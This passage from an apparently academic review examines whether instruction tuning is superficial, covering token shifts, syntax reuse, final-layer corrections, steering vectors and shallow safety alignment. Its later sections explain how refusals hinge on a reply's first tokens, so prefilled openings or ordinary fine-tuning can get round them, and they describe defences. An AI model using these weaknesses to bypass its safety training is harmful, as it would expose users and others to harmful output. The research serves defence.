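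The average is also a poor measure for this purpose. The tuned OLMo model used Markdown headers at almost 2,100 times the corpus rate, and this one feature accounts for more than four-fifths of its score of 104.6. When one feature dominates, a test across features is unlikely to detect a change in the others. Mahapatra doesn't name the test behind the p-values. A non-significant average doesn't mean that two models write alike, since Juzek and Ward found 814 words with significant increases in the Llama-3.2-3B pair. The Mistral pair is mismatched because it compares version 0.3 of the base model with version 0.2 of the tuned one.

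The study gives some reason to doubt that tuning is the only source of the assistant's style. The untuned Llama-3.1-8B used "delve into" at about 178 times the corpus rate, the highest of all 13 models. This might be because its pretraining data included chatbot text, or because a few outputs repeated the phrase many times. Base models sometimes get stuck in loops. In Reinhart and colleagues' data, Llama 3 8B used "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because one text repeated the name 308 times.

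### Reuse of syntax in eight pairs

Word counts miss changes in how a model builds its sentences. Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, studied these changes in eight pairs of Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The models replaced one speaker in 707 everyday English conversations, writing up to 40 tokens per turn. A parser broke each turn into grammatical rules, such as "a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase". Eberstadt then checked which rules from the human speaker's last turn reappeared in the model's reply.

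Tuned models reused more of the rules than their base models in all eight pairs. If tuning made no difference, all eight pairs would differ in the same direction less than 1 percent of the time (p = 0.0078). The odds that a given rule would reappear were 1.56 times as high for the tuned models. But their replies also contained more distinct rules, which gave them more chances to match. When Eberstadt held the number of rules in the reply constant, the coefficient for tuning changed from +0.447 to −0.505, which means the odds were about 40 percent lower for the tuned models.

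An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose the human turn contains 20 rules. The base model's reply contains 8 rules, 4 of which match the human's, and the tuned model's reply contains 15, 6 of which match. The tuned model reuses more of the human's rules than the base model does (30 percent compared with 20 percent), but a smaller share of the rules in its reply match the human's (40 percent compared with 50 percent).

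Tuned models also overlapped more with unrelated turns from other conversations, so much of the increase doesn't come from copying the speaker. Tuning also changes how many rules a reply contains, so the adjusted figure, as Eberstadt notes, describes replies of similar size and doesn't isolate a causal effect of tuning.

Eberstadt's result shows that tuning changes the amount and variety of sentence structure even in replies of at most 40 tokens, though Eberstadt didn't count discourse markers. A list of shifted words wouldn't reveal this change. A model that writes more sentences has more places to begin one with "However", so researchers who count the word in future should report its rate per sentence as well as per million words.

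## Is the change only a matter of style?

Tuned models differ from their base models in vocabulary and grammar as well as in discourse markers, but someone could still call all of these differences style. Discussions of the superficial alignment hypothesis often run three claims together:

- Tuning changes the preferred token at only a few positions.
- The tokens that change are mostly stylistic.
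- The model learned nothing deeper than a way of responding.

None of these claims follows from the others. If a developer trained a model to answer in pirate slang, most tokens might shift, but the model would have learned no new facts. In the bleach-and-vinegar example, only one token shifted, but the two models gave opposite advice.

Replaying a tuned model's reply through the base model shows which tokens changed, but not what the tuned model needed to choose them, so it can't show whether the model learned anything deeper than style.

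### Few tokens shift after training on new subject matter

*ADEPT* is a useful test case because its researchers set out to add knowledge. They continued pretraining base models on medical or mathematical text, then applied Lin and colleagues' rank classes to the new models' output on MMLU exam questions.

They compared two ways of training. One updates all the weights. The other first removes each layer in turn to see how much the model's general predictions suffer, then copies the layers that matter least and trains only the copies. The selective method shifted far fewer tokens:

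| Training text | Weights trained | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | All | 75.59% | 18.80% | 5.61% |
| Medical | Copied layers only | 88.78% | 9.04% | 2.18% |
| Mathematical | All | 85.45% | 10.18% | 4.37% |
| Mathematical | Copied layers only | 91.51% | 7.25% | 1.24% |

All four shares of shifted tokens are below the 7.8 percent for Llama-2 and its chat version. Yet the most strongly shifted tokens included words that are not stylistic: "prescription", "diagnosis" and "therapy" after selective medical training, and "theorem" and "equation" after mathematical training.

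The models also scored higher on tests of medicine and maths. With the selective method, Llama3-8B's score on CMB, a Chinese medical benchmark, rose from 35.6 to 61.8 percent, and Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, rose from 57.6 to 70.5 percent. Training all of Qwen3-1.7B's weights shifted more tokens but lowered its GSM8K accuracy to 51.9 percent.

The percentages need some caution because the researchers don't state which model the figures describe. Most MMLU questions also have nothing to do with medicine, so medical training had few chances to change the answers. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with exam questions, which were part of the training material. Still, training can shift about 2 percent of a model's tokens and make it much better at a subject, so a small share of shifted tokens is not evidence that training was superficial. This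 result doesn't show whether instruction tuning teaches anything comparable.

### A correction to the final layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of tuning is superficial. They count a change as superficial if a model can make it at the very last step, when it chooses the next token, without changing how it processes the text before that. Their method has four steps:

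1. The base model's layers, f_base, turn the text so far, x_t, into a list of numbers called the hidden state: h_t = f_base(x_t). For Llama-2-7b, the list has 4,096 numbers.
2. A final linear layer, W_base, turns the hidden state into one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary: W_base h_t.
3. The researchers freeze everything in the base model and add a trainable correction, ΔW, to the final layer. The scores become (W_base + ΔW) h_t.
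4. They give the same text to the chat model and adjust ΔW until the corrected probabilities are as close as possible to the chat model's.

The quantity they minimise is a KL divergence, summed over all token positions in the training text:

Loss = Σ_t KL(P_chat(· | x_t) ‖ P_corrected(· | x_t))

Distillation trains one model to match another's predictions. Chen and colleagues chose it over ordinary fine-tuning on written answers because those answers could have contained knowledge the chat model didn't have.

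The correction gives each token its own 4,096 weights, which it multiplies by the hidden state. It can therefore raise the score of "To" when the hidden state indicates that a maths answer is about to begin, and leave it unchanged elsewhere. It can't change what the frozen layers compute from a given text. But once the corrected model has written "To", the layers process that word too, so their input differs from what it would have been without the correction.

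The table gives the results for Llama-2. GSM is the GSM8K set of maths problems. The toxicity score comes from an automatic classifier, and the harmful rate is the share of replies that a GPT grader gave the worst rating. The TruthfulQA figure is the share of answers that were both true and informative.

| Model | GSM accuracy | Toxicity score (ToxiGen) | Harmful rate (AdvBench) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
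| 7B base | 0.037 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 7B base with correction | 0.140 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| 7B chat | 0.230 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| 13B base | 0.066 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| 13B base with correction | 0.226 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| 13B chat | 0.324 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 |

On harmful and toxic output, the corrected models did as well as the chat models. In maths, the correction recovered 53 percent of the chat model's gain for the 7B model and 62 percent for the 13B model. On TruthfulQA, the corrected 7B model fell only two answers short of its chat version, though the test had just 100 questions.

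The maths result varies a lot between model families. The correction recovered about 25 percent of the gain for Mistral-7B and 38 percent for a 3B Qwen model. Whether most of alignment is superficial would therefore depend on the model and the task.

Chen and colleagues also plotted KL divergence along the reply for 100 test questions. The correction brought the divergence close to zero over roughly the first ten tokens but left it higher after that. They conclude that tuning's changes to the opening are mostly superficial, while later changes involve deeper knowledge. Openings also vary less from one reply to another than later text does, which probably makes them easier for any method to learn.

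### A bakery bill with the right layout and the wrong total

One test question shows what the correction changed and what it didn't. Toula buys 3 dozen donuts at $68 per dozen, 2 dozen mini cupcakes at $80 per dozen and 6 dozen mini cheesecakes at $55 per dozen. The correct total is $694:

3 × 68 + 2 × 80 + 6 × 55 = 204 + 160 + 330 = 694

| Model | How it answers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Adds the three prices and ignores the quantities | $203 |
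| Base with correction | Opens with "To find", works out 204, 160 and 330, then concludes with "Therefore" | $894 |
| Chat | Opens with "To find", works out the same three amounts in a numbered list, then concludes with "Therefore" | $694 |

The correction put "To" where the base model would have written heading marks, and later put the beginning of "Therefore" where it would have written "The". Although these look like changes of style, the corrected model also multiplied each price by its quantity, which the base model had not done. It adopted the right method along with the layout, then made a mistake in the addition.

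Chen and colleagues also replayed the chat model's answer through the base model. At the first digit of the total, where the chat model wrote "6", the base model preferred "8". It made the same mistake even with the chat model's well-organised working in its context. They take this as a sign that tuning improved the model's ability to combine information from the text, an improvement that a correction to the final layer can't supply. A single example can't establish that, but it does show that one shifted digit may matter more than all the stylistic shifts in the reply.

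The new layout helped on some problems but not others. When a question asked how many times an alarm rang in total, the base model added the wrong numbers and got stuck in a loop, while the corrected model broke the problem into steps and reached the right answer, 22. In another problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, for a total of 540 metres. The corrected model began "To determine the total distance" and set out a multiplication, but it left out the three sessions per week and arrived at 180 metres, as the base model had.

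### Is a change to the final layer always superficial?

The correction is shallow because it comes last, but it isn't small. For Llama-2-7b, it has 4,096 × 32,000 entries, or about 131 million, equal to roughly 2 percent of the number of weights in the whole model. This size sets an upper limit on what the correction could store. It doesn't measure how much the correction learned, since the training set had only about 3,100 questions. But a correction of this size could store much more than a list of common opening phrases.

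Chen and colleagues' definition of "superficial" also does not separate style from content. If a base model's hidden state contains a correct fact but the final layer ranks a popular misconception higher, the correction could reverse that order. They would count this change as superficial, even though the reader would get a different answer. Their method measures how much of the chat model's behaviour can be recovered from what the base model has already computed, which is useful to know but is not the stylistic share of tuning.

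The choice of training questions also affects the results. Chen and colleagues trained the correction on 1,000 questions from GSM, 1,000 from ToxiGen, 421 from AdvBench and 717 from TruthfulQA, setting aside 5 percent for validation. They then tested it on other questions from the same four collections. The correction may therefore have learned patterns specific to these collections, and it's unclear how well it would work on other kinds of requests, such as those for travel advice or a poem.

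This also makes one of their comparisons unfair. They report that the correction did better than tuning on the LIMA examples, which raised the 7B model's GSM accuracy only to 0.058. But LIMA contains general requests, while the correction was trained on a thousand problems of the same type as the test. Training both methods on the same questions would show how much of the advantage comes from distillation and how much from the choice of data.

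### Reasoning improves after the format has settled

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the hypothesis by tuning base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on increasing numbers of examples. They measured performance on mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that require combining two facts. If tuning taught only a format, performance should level off after a small number of examples.

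Instead, performance P kept rising with the number of examples D, approximately as a power law:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by 10^(1/5), or about 1.6. Such a curve can describe only part of the range, since accuracy can't exceed 100 percent.

The researchers used GPT-4o to classify the errors made by the base Llama-3-8B model and by versions tuned on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full training set. Most of the improvement in formatting came from the first 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors continued to fall with more training data. This is some of the best evidence that learning a format and learning to solve a task are different processes. The researchers also report that the total number of maths mistakes closely tracks the number of reasoning errors (r² = 0.98), but this adds little because the total also tracks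 formatting errors (r² = 0.93) and there are only four training sizes.

They also tuned two copies of Llama-3-8B for each task, one on the 1,000 LIMA examples and one on 1,000 examples of the task itself. For grade-school maths, the results were:

| Training examples | Correct answers | Share of comparisons that GPT-4o judged it to have won |
|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 14.7% | 84.4% |
| Maths problems | 46.5% | 0.24% |

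The judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was wrong more often, apparently because it answered like a chatbot. LIMA's original evaluation also relied on preferences between replies, so it could easily have missed a lack of mathematical ability. The effect doesn't occur in every task, though. On questions that combine two facts, the task-trained model was both more accurate and preferred more often.

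A further experiment tested whether a model can learn new facts from fine-tuning. The researchers collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3-8B's training data ends, and wrote two questions about each. One asked for a fact directly, such as which artist had Spotify's most streamed song of 2023. The other required a further step, such as naming that artist's father. Training on the direct questions and their answers raised the base model's accuracy on the two-step questions from 12 to 37 percent. So a model can gain knowledge from fine-tuning as well as pretraining, and can use it to answer other questions.

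A version first trained to reason in steps, using only older facts, improved from 27 to 55 percent. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that tuning for reasoning helps a model absorb new knowledge. But this version gained 28 points and the base model gained 25, so it already had most of its lead before it learned about the events. The evidence is stronger when the prompt states the event, because the reasoning version then gained 44 points and the base model gained 22.

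These results are evidence against a strict version of the hypothesis, in which a few examples are enough to bring out everything a model can do. Zhou and colleagues originally stated it more cautiously, writing that models learn "almost entirely" during pretraining. A model that improves after training on thousands of maths problems may also have learned to reason better, or only to use an existing ability more reliably.

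### Superficial as a matter of program length

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* offers a definition that doesn't depend on the words "knowledge" or "style". Its researchers ask how much information someone must add to a pretrained model to reach a given score. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, the complexity is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target with access to the model:

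C(T_δ | θ) = min {length(P) : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ}

The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many tasks would require a very long program without the model but only a short one with it. The definition includes a target score because a short program may be enough for 75 percent accuracy, while 95 percent may require a much longer one.

There is no general way to compute the shortest program, so the researchers built programs of several types and recorded the length and score of each. Some contained a compressed prompt, some contained a small set of extra weights, and others contained compressed training examples with instructions to fine-tune the model on them. The code of standard software libraries didn't count towards the length. Each length is an upper limit, since a shorter program may reach the same score.

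Without adaptation, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent on GSM8K. A program of only 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2 percent. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4 percent, and much longer programs improved it little further.

The researchers use this result to answer Raghavendra and colleagues. Even if performance keeps rising with more examples, a model can still reach a high score with little added information. They also tested training only the final layer of Olmo3-7B and found that it produced programs that were neither short nor accurate. They see no reason to restrict "superficial" to what a linear layer can extract, since a change that is impossible at the final layer may need only a short prompt.

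The three accounts therefore give different verdicts on the same kind of maths problem:

| Work | What counts as superficial | Verdict on grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Whatever a correction to the final layer can reproduce | Partly superficial |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Style and format, which a few examples can teach | Mostly not superficial |
| *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* | Whatever a short program can achieve with the pretrained model | Largely superficial, up to a high score |

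Program length also has limits as a measure of depth. Suppose a shop wants a model to answer customers' questions about its returns policy. Doing this without a language model would take a very long program, but with one, a prompt of a few hundred bytes containing the policy might be enough. The adaptation would count as superficial even though the model had never seen the policy. Length also ignores computation, so a short program that trains the model for weeks could still count as a superficial adaptation.

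The study also compared models before and after post-training, which covers all the stages after pretraining. Pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, while the post-trained models gained little from programs longer than about 10,000 bits. This fits the idea that tuning makes existing abilities easier to reach. But post-training also raised the best score, from 58.4 to 82.8 percent for SmolLM3, which is higher than any of the programs for the pretrained model reached. The post-training data included the training material for GSM8K, which may explain part of both results.

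### Features that appear only in the chat model

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the hidden states of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They used a crosscoder, a separate network that describes both models' hidden states as combinations of the same set of features. A feature might correspond to a topic, a type of question or a grammatical form.

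Each feature j has one direction in the base model, d_base, and another in the chat model, d_chat. The length of a direction indicates how much the crosscoder uses that feature to describe the model. A score between 0 and 1 compares the two lengths:

Δ_j = ½ × (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

If the directions are equally long, the score is 0.5. If the base model's direction has zero length, the score is 1 and the feature seems to exist only in the chat model.

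Minder and colleagues found that the original version of this method wrongly labels some shared features as chat-only. It penalises the length of every direction, which can push the base model's direction for a shared feature to zero. It can also miss a shared feature if the base model's version is split among several other features. To detect these errors, they checked how well each supposedly chat-only feature could explain the base model's hidden states, and found that many were present in both models.

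A revised crosscoder without the length penalty avoided most of these errors. It still found features specific to the chat model, including ones for false information, personal questions and refusal. In tests, such features also helped close the gap between the two models' predictions.

These features are hard to describe as only wording, because a model has to represent something about the content of a request to respond to a false statement in it. But the results don't show that tuning added information about which statements are false. The base model may already have contained that information, and tuning may have created a single feature that links it to a suitable response. Some of the chat-specific features also concern the special markers around a chat message, which there is little reason for a base model to represent. The comparison covers only one layer of one pair of small models.

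### What a single opening word can do

The clearest evidence that an apparently stylistic token can affect accuracy comes from reinforcement learning. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) froze a model and trained only a steering vector, a list of a few thousand numbers added to the hidden state at every position. Training rewarded correct answers to maths problems and adjusted the vector to make them more likely.

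When the vector, s, is added after the last layer, its effect is easy to work out. Leaving aside a normalisation step, the scores become

W(h_t + s) = W h_t + W s

The vector adds the same bonus to a token's score at every position. This makes it much more restricted than Chen and colleagues' correction, which can depend on the text.

The same bonus can still have very different effects on probability. A bonus of 2, for example, multiplies a token's odds by about 7.4. This raises a probability of 20 percent to about 65 percent, but a probability of 0.01 percent only to about 0.07 percent. The vector therefore changes a token's probability most where the token was already plausible.

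In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the token "To" gained most, mainly at the first position of the reply. This one vector closed more than half of the gap in average accuracy between the base model and the fully trained model on six maths benchmarks. Putting "To" at the start of the base model's answer, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, which is about three-quarters of the vector's gain and more than a third of the gain from full training.

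For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the favoured opening was "Step", which also helped, but the vector closed only a modest part of the gap. This model was already instruction-tuned, so it may have had less to gain from a better opening. The Qwen result may also depend on that model's pretraining, which could have included many worked solutions that begin with "To".

Other vectors changed more than the opening. A vector added one layer earlier improved Qwen's accuracy further, mostly by acting through the part of the final block that transforms each position separately. It promoted "To", but it also promoted "calculations" over "solution" at one point in a reply, which Sinii and colleagues think may have kept the model from finishing too early. When the model sampled its replies, no single-layer vector matched the accuracy of vectors at all layers together. So even for Qwen, a better opening is only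 part of what reinforcement learning can achieve.

An earlier study, *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), trained vectors for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K and identified the tokens whose directions were most similar to each vector. Near the end of the network, these were discourse markers in the strict sense, linking words such as "because", "therefore" and "however". In a middle layer, they were words about checking and validating results. The late-layer result suggests that training for correct answers can favour discourse markers, but similarity alone doesn't show that these words improved accuracy. The comparison is also less reliable for early layers. At layer 2, the vector resembled programming terms, although the task was arithmetic.

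### Can a word be stylistic and still change the answer?

A token can be stylistic in the finished text and still affect what the model writes next. For example, an editor could delete "To find the total cost" from a solution without changing the result, so the opening "To" is stylistic in that sense. But forcing the model to begin with a different word may change the rest of the answer.

An opening that leads to written working gives a language model more steps in which to solve a problem, even if it adds no knowledge, because the model performs a limited amount of computation for each token and can use what it has already written. In the bakery problem, the corrected model wrote down 204, 160 and 330 before adding them, while the base model added the three prices directly, without these intermediate results. The token-swapping experiments on competition maths are consistent with this explanation,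 since a small share of borrowed tokens led the base model to write longer and more accurate solutions.

By contrast, a greeting such as "Thank you for asking" may set a polite tone, but we have no obvious reason to expect it to improve arithmetic. Both "Thank" and "To" can appear in a list of frequently shifted stylistic tokens, so we can't tell from the list alone whether the changes are cosmetic.

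Researchers could test whether the word "To" itself helps a base model or whether it helps by leading the model to write out its working. They could give the model the same problems with different openings, such as "To", a greeting, and an instruction to work in steps that doesn't contain the word "To". They would record how accurate the answers were and whether the model wrote out its working. If "To" and the instruction helped equally and the greeting didn't help, the benefit would come from the working, and "To" would be just one way to start it.

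## Are refusals and safety disclaimers also carried by a few tokens?

An opening word can affect whether a model works through a maths problem, and it can determine whether the model answers a harmful request. Lin and colleagues nevertheless count safety disclaimers as stylistic in their abstract, although elsewhere in the paper they say that refusal tokens shift in addition to stylistic ones.

### Why "cannot" is a doubtful case of style

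Calling refusals and disclaimers stylistic has some basis. Refusals use a few stock phrases that hardly vary with the topic and contain no information about it. A disclaimer such as "However, you should ask a doctor" can follow a complete answer, and an editor could cut it without removing what the user asked for.

A refusal, though, replaces the answer. "I'm sorry, but I cannot help with that" would still be a refusal without the apology, but changing "cannot" to "can" would turn it into an agreement to help.

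An opening word such as "Here" only introduces the list in a reply about recipes, but after a harmful request it can commit the model to complying. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared a small reasoning model, Qwen3-0.6B, with a copy of itself that had been given a safety instruction. Both predicted the tokens of the original model's replies to 500 harmful requests. The KL divergence between their predictions peaked in the first 10 tokens and faded after about the 30th. It was especially large at "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", even after allowing for their early position. The two copies had the same weights, so this experiment shows where a safety instruction changes the predictions, which may not be where tuning changes them.

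### A refusal opening makes a base model much safer

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied refusals in base and tuned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, using 330 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 percent of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the tuned Gemma began 96.7 percent with "I am unable".

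They then gave the base models the beginning of a refusal and let them write the rest. The table shows the share of replies that a GPT-4 judge rated as harmful:

| Opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without any help, the tuned models scored 0 and 2.1 percent, so a few words were enough to bring the base models close to them. The apology alone removed most of the harmful replies, although it doesn't state a refusal. Adding "but I cannot" removed most of the rest.

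These figures probably make the base models look slightly safer than they are. The judge scored replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful, so an incoherent or partly harmful reply could count as safe. The experiment also supplied the opening of the refusal every time. A base model can continue a refusal because pretraining text contains many of them, but it still has to learn when to begin one.

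### The same curve has a different meaning on harmful text

Qi and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the two models at each token of harmful answers to the 330 requests. The answers came from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. In both the Llama-2 and Gemma pairs, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. The researchers call this pattern shallow safety alignment.

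The curve looks like the one Lin and colleagues found for ordinary chat, but it comes from different text. Lin and colleagues used the tuned model's own replies, so agreement late in a reply meant that the base model could continue like an assistant. When the text is a harmful answer, the same agreement means that the tuned model continues much as the base model would.

Tuning can make a whole harmful answer improbable by changing only how it starts, because the answer's probability is the probability of starting it times the probability of finishing it once started. Suppose a base model starts a harmful answer with probability 0.7 and, once started, finishes it with probability 0.9, for a total of 0.63. If tuning lowers only the first number to 0.001, the total falls to 0.0009, even though the model is still as likely to finish a harmful answer once it has started one. Refusals that depend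 on the opening are fragile, because a model may comply with a request it would normally refuse if its reply begins differently.

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training examples, which give the model little practice at stopping a harmful answer halfway. People who write model answers for SFT don't normally begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In RLHF, the model is scored on its own replies, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it produces almost no harmful beginnings for the reward model to penalise.

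*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a mathematical argument that if the first words of a reply make the rest easy to predict, the later positions have small gradients, whichever training objective the developer uses. Gradients determine how much training adjusts the weights, so most of the learning then happens at the tokens that begin the refusal.

### Teaching a model to stop partway through

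The first remedy that Qi and colleagues tried was to supply the missing practice. They wrote 256 training examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and a refusal follows. In half of the draws, the refusal came at the very beginning. In the other half, it came after *k* tokens of the harmful answer, with *k* chosen at random from 1 to 100. They mixed these examples with ordinary requests, for which the target was the original model's own reply:

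Loss = 0.2 × E[−log P(refusal | request, first k harmful tokens)] + 0.8 × E[−log P(original reply | ordinary request)]

The second term discourages the model from changing its behaviour on harmless requests. After this training, Llama-2-7B-Chat diverged much more from its base model at later positions in harmful answers. In eight tests of ways to get round its refusals, its failure rate ranged from 36.5 to 84.3 percent before retraining and from 1.0 to 19.0 percent afterwards. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 51.8 to 49.5 percent.

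Meta hasn't published the full training pipeline for Llama-2-chat, so the team could only add these examples to a finished model. The result doesn't show how well the examples would work as part of the original tuning.

### Protecting the first five tokens

The second remedy deals with later fine-tuning, which can weaken refusals even when the new data are harmless. Qi and colleagues changed the training loss so that the first few tokens resist change. For each token y_t in the new training data, let

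Δ_t = log P_start(y_t | x_t) − log P_new(y_t | x_t)

where P_start is the model before fine-tuning and P_new is the model during it. The adjustment that ordinary fine-tuning would make at that token is then multiplied by a weight:

w_t = 2 / (1 + exp(−β_t Δ_t))

The weight is 1 at the start of training and shrinks as the token becomes more probable than it was before training. A larger β_t makes it shrink faster. The team set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token is ten times as probable as before, its weight is about 0.48 at the first position, 0.02 at each of the next four and 0.89 after that. Training can therefore keep changing the later text after it has nearly stopped changing the opening.

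For Llama-2-7B-Chat, which gave harmful replies to 1.5 percent of the test requests before fine-tuning, the results on three ordinary tasks were:

| New task | Harmful replies, ordinary fine-tuning | Harmful replies, protected opening | Task score, ordinary | Task score, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
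| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on data designed to remove refusals raised the share of harmful responses to as much as 90.9 percent, while the protected version kept it at or below 10.9 percent.

Qi and colleagues describe the task scores as comparable, which is fair for the first two tasks. In maths, the protected model's score rose from 25.5 to 37.4 instead of 41.7, so it lost about a quarter of the improvement. This fits the earlier evidence that the opening of a solution affects its accuracy, though the team didn't test that explanation. Gemma needed protection less, because ordinary fine-tuning on these tasks left its share of harmful responses below 3 percent.

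### Is the late agreement unfinished learning?

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, interpret the late agreement differently. They argue that training signals weaken along the reply, so safety training starts to change the model's preferences at later positions but never finishes. As evidence, they look for "base-favoured tokens", which the base model considers more probable than the tuned model does:

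B_t = {v : P_base(v | x_t) > P_tuned(v | x_t)}

The most frequent tokens were punctuation, other formatting tokens and common words, with few openly harmful words. In harmful contexts, the team counted about 45 at the first positions and 35 from the 15th position onwards. In harmless contexts, the counts were 30 and 25.

The definition doesn't fit the claim well. Each model's probabilities add up to one, so if tuning makes one token more likely, it must make another less likely, and base-favoured tokens exist wherever the two models differ. These are the tokens that tuning made less likely. A line break that falls from 30 to 10 percent counts as base-favoured, although tuning has changed it a lot, while one that stays at 30 percent doesn't count, although the base model's preference has survived. The number of base-favoured tokens also fell later in the reply, where learning is least complete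 according to the theory.

These counts also come from a mismatched pair of models, the base model Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a tuned model from the previous release. The tuned model didn't start from that base, so some of the tokens may reflect differences between two rounds of pretraining. That would probably inflate all four counts. It might affect the gap between harmful and harmless contexts less, but only if the mismatch adds about the same number to each. The finding about formatting is more reliable because the appendix shows similar tokens for four matching pairs of base and tuned models.

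Bach and colleagues also tested whether these tokens matter. While Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was writing, they lowered the score of each base-favoured token in proportion to the gap between the models:

new score = tuned score − α × (base score − tuned score)

In one safety test, the failure rate fell from 47.5 to 0.2 percent, and most scores on general benchmarks barely moved. However, the rule penalises every token that the base model favours, including any harmful ones, so it exaggerates the whole difference between the two models. To show that formatting and punctuation are responsible, the team would have to penalise only those tokens.

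A version that builds the penalty into training also helped, though unevenly. Failures in a similar test fell from 90.1 to 14.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 85.9 to 44.3 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the failure rate was 0.5 percent, compared with 0.8 percent after training on Qi and colleagues' recovery examples. Training on those examples uses the ordinary SFT loss and still changes the later positions, so weak late gradients don't make such changes impossible. The choice of training examples explains at least a large part of the pattern.

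### The list of "safety tokens" depends on the text

In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution about lists of tokens. They made a copy of a tuned model refuse almost everything by adding a fixed vector to its hidden states. They then found the 50 tokens whose probability the vector most often raised, and trained the original model to match the copy on those tokens alone.

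For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the list depended on how much of the reply was examined. It contained "I", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" when only the first position was included, and "illegal", "unethical" and "harmful" when seven positions were. Those last three words give reasons for refusing, so it's hard to call them stylistic.

The source of the replies mattered even more. When the team used replies from the unaltered Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the list consisted mostly of paragraph breaks, and the model learned to insert blank lines instead of refusing. Formatting tokens can evidently dominate such a list even if they have little to do with safety.

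With suitable tokens and 100 harmful requests, the method cut the average failure rate on seven safety tests from 4.59 to 1.48 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and general ability hardly changed. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the rate fell only from 3.75 to 3.54 percent. All the models could already refuse, so Li and colleagues show that a few tokens can be enough to strengthen refusals, but not that a few would be enough to teach a base model to refuse.

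### Does newer training reach further into the reply?

Some safety training also affects tokens well past the start of a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) studies preference training in stages and measures how strongly it suppresses the tokens of unsafe replies. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale. Total suppression over the reply was about three times that of standard DPO in all three models.

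*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety before they answer. On safety data, KL divergence from the starting model stayed high throughout the reply, while on general data it stayed low. This suggests that the training changed more than writing style, since a change in style alone would probably have raised divergence on both.

In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model first assesses the request and then writes a token that states its decision. The versions with and without safety training diverged throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision, and the difference faded afterward. A few tokens still decide the outcome, but they come after some written reasoning.

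Fu and colleagues deliberately concentrate the change by training a model on its own replies, so that most of the correction falls on the early tokens that determine whether it complies. They argue that supervised fine-tuning harms reasoning because it spreads its changes over the whole response. How far the changes extend into a response also doesn't measure safety by itself, because a model could diverge from its base at every position and still give harmful answers.

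These are all research methods, and none of the studies tracks released assistants from one year to the next. Bach and colleagues still found the pattern in Llama 3.1, where KL divergence on harmful requests fell from about 1.8 early in the reply to 0.5 later. This gives developers a reason to test whether a model can stop partway through a bad answer, because a high refusal rate on ordinary test requests is weak evidence that it can.

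### Refusing and recognising harm are separate

Although the shift in tokens is shallow, evidence from hidden states suggests that models have an internal sense of which requests are harmful and haven't just learned a phrase. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined three chat models from the Llama and Qwen families. The hidden states grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful at the last token of the user's request, and mainly by whether the model would refuse at the last token before the reply, after the chat template's closing markers. Even when a model accepted a harmful request, its hidden state at the end of the request still resembled those for other harmful requests.

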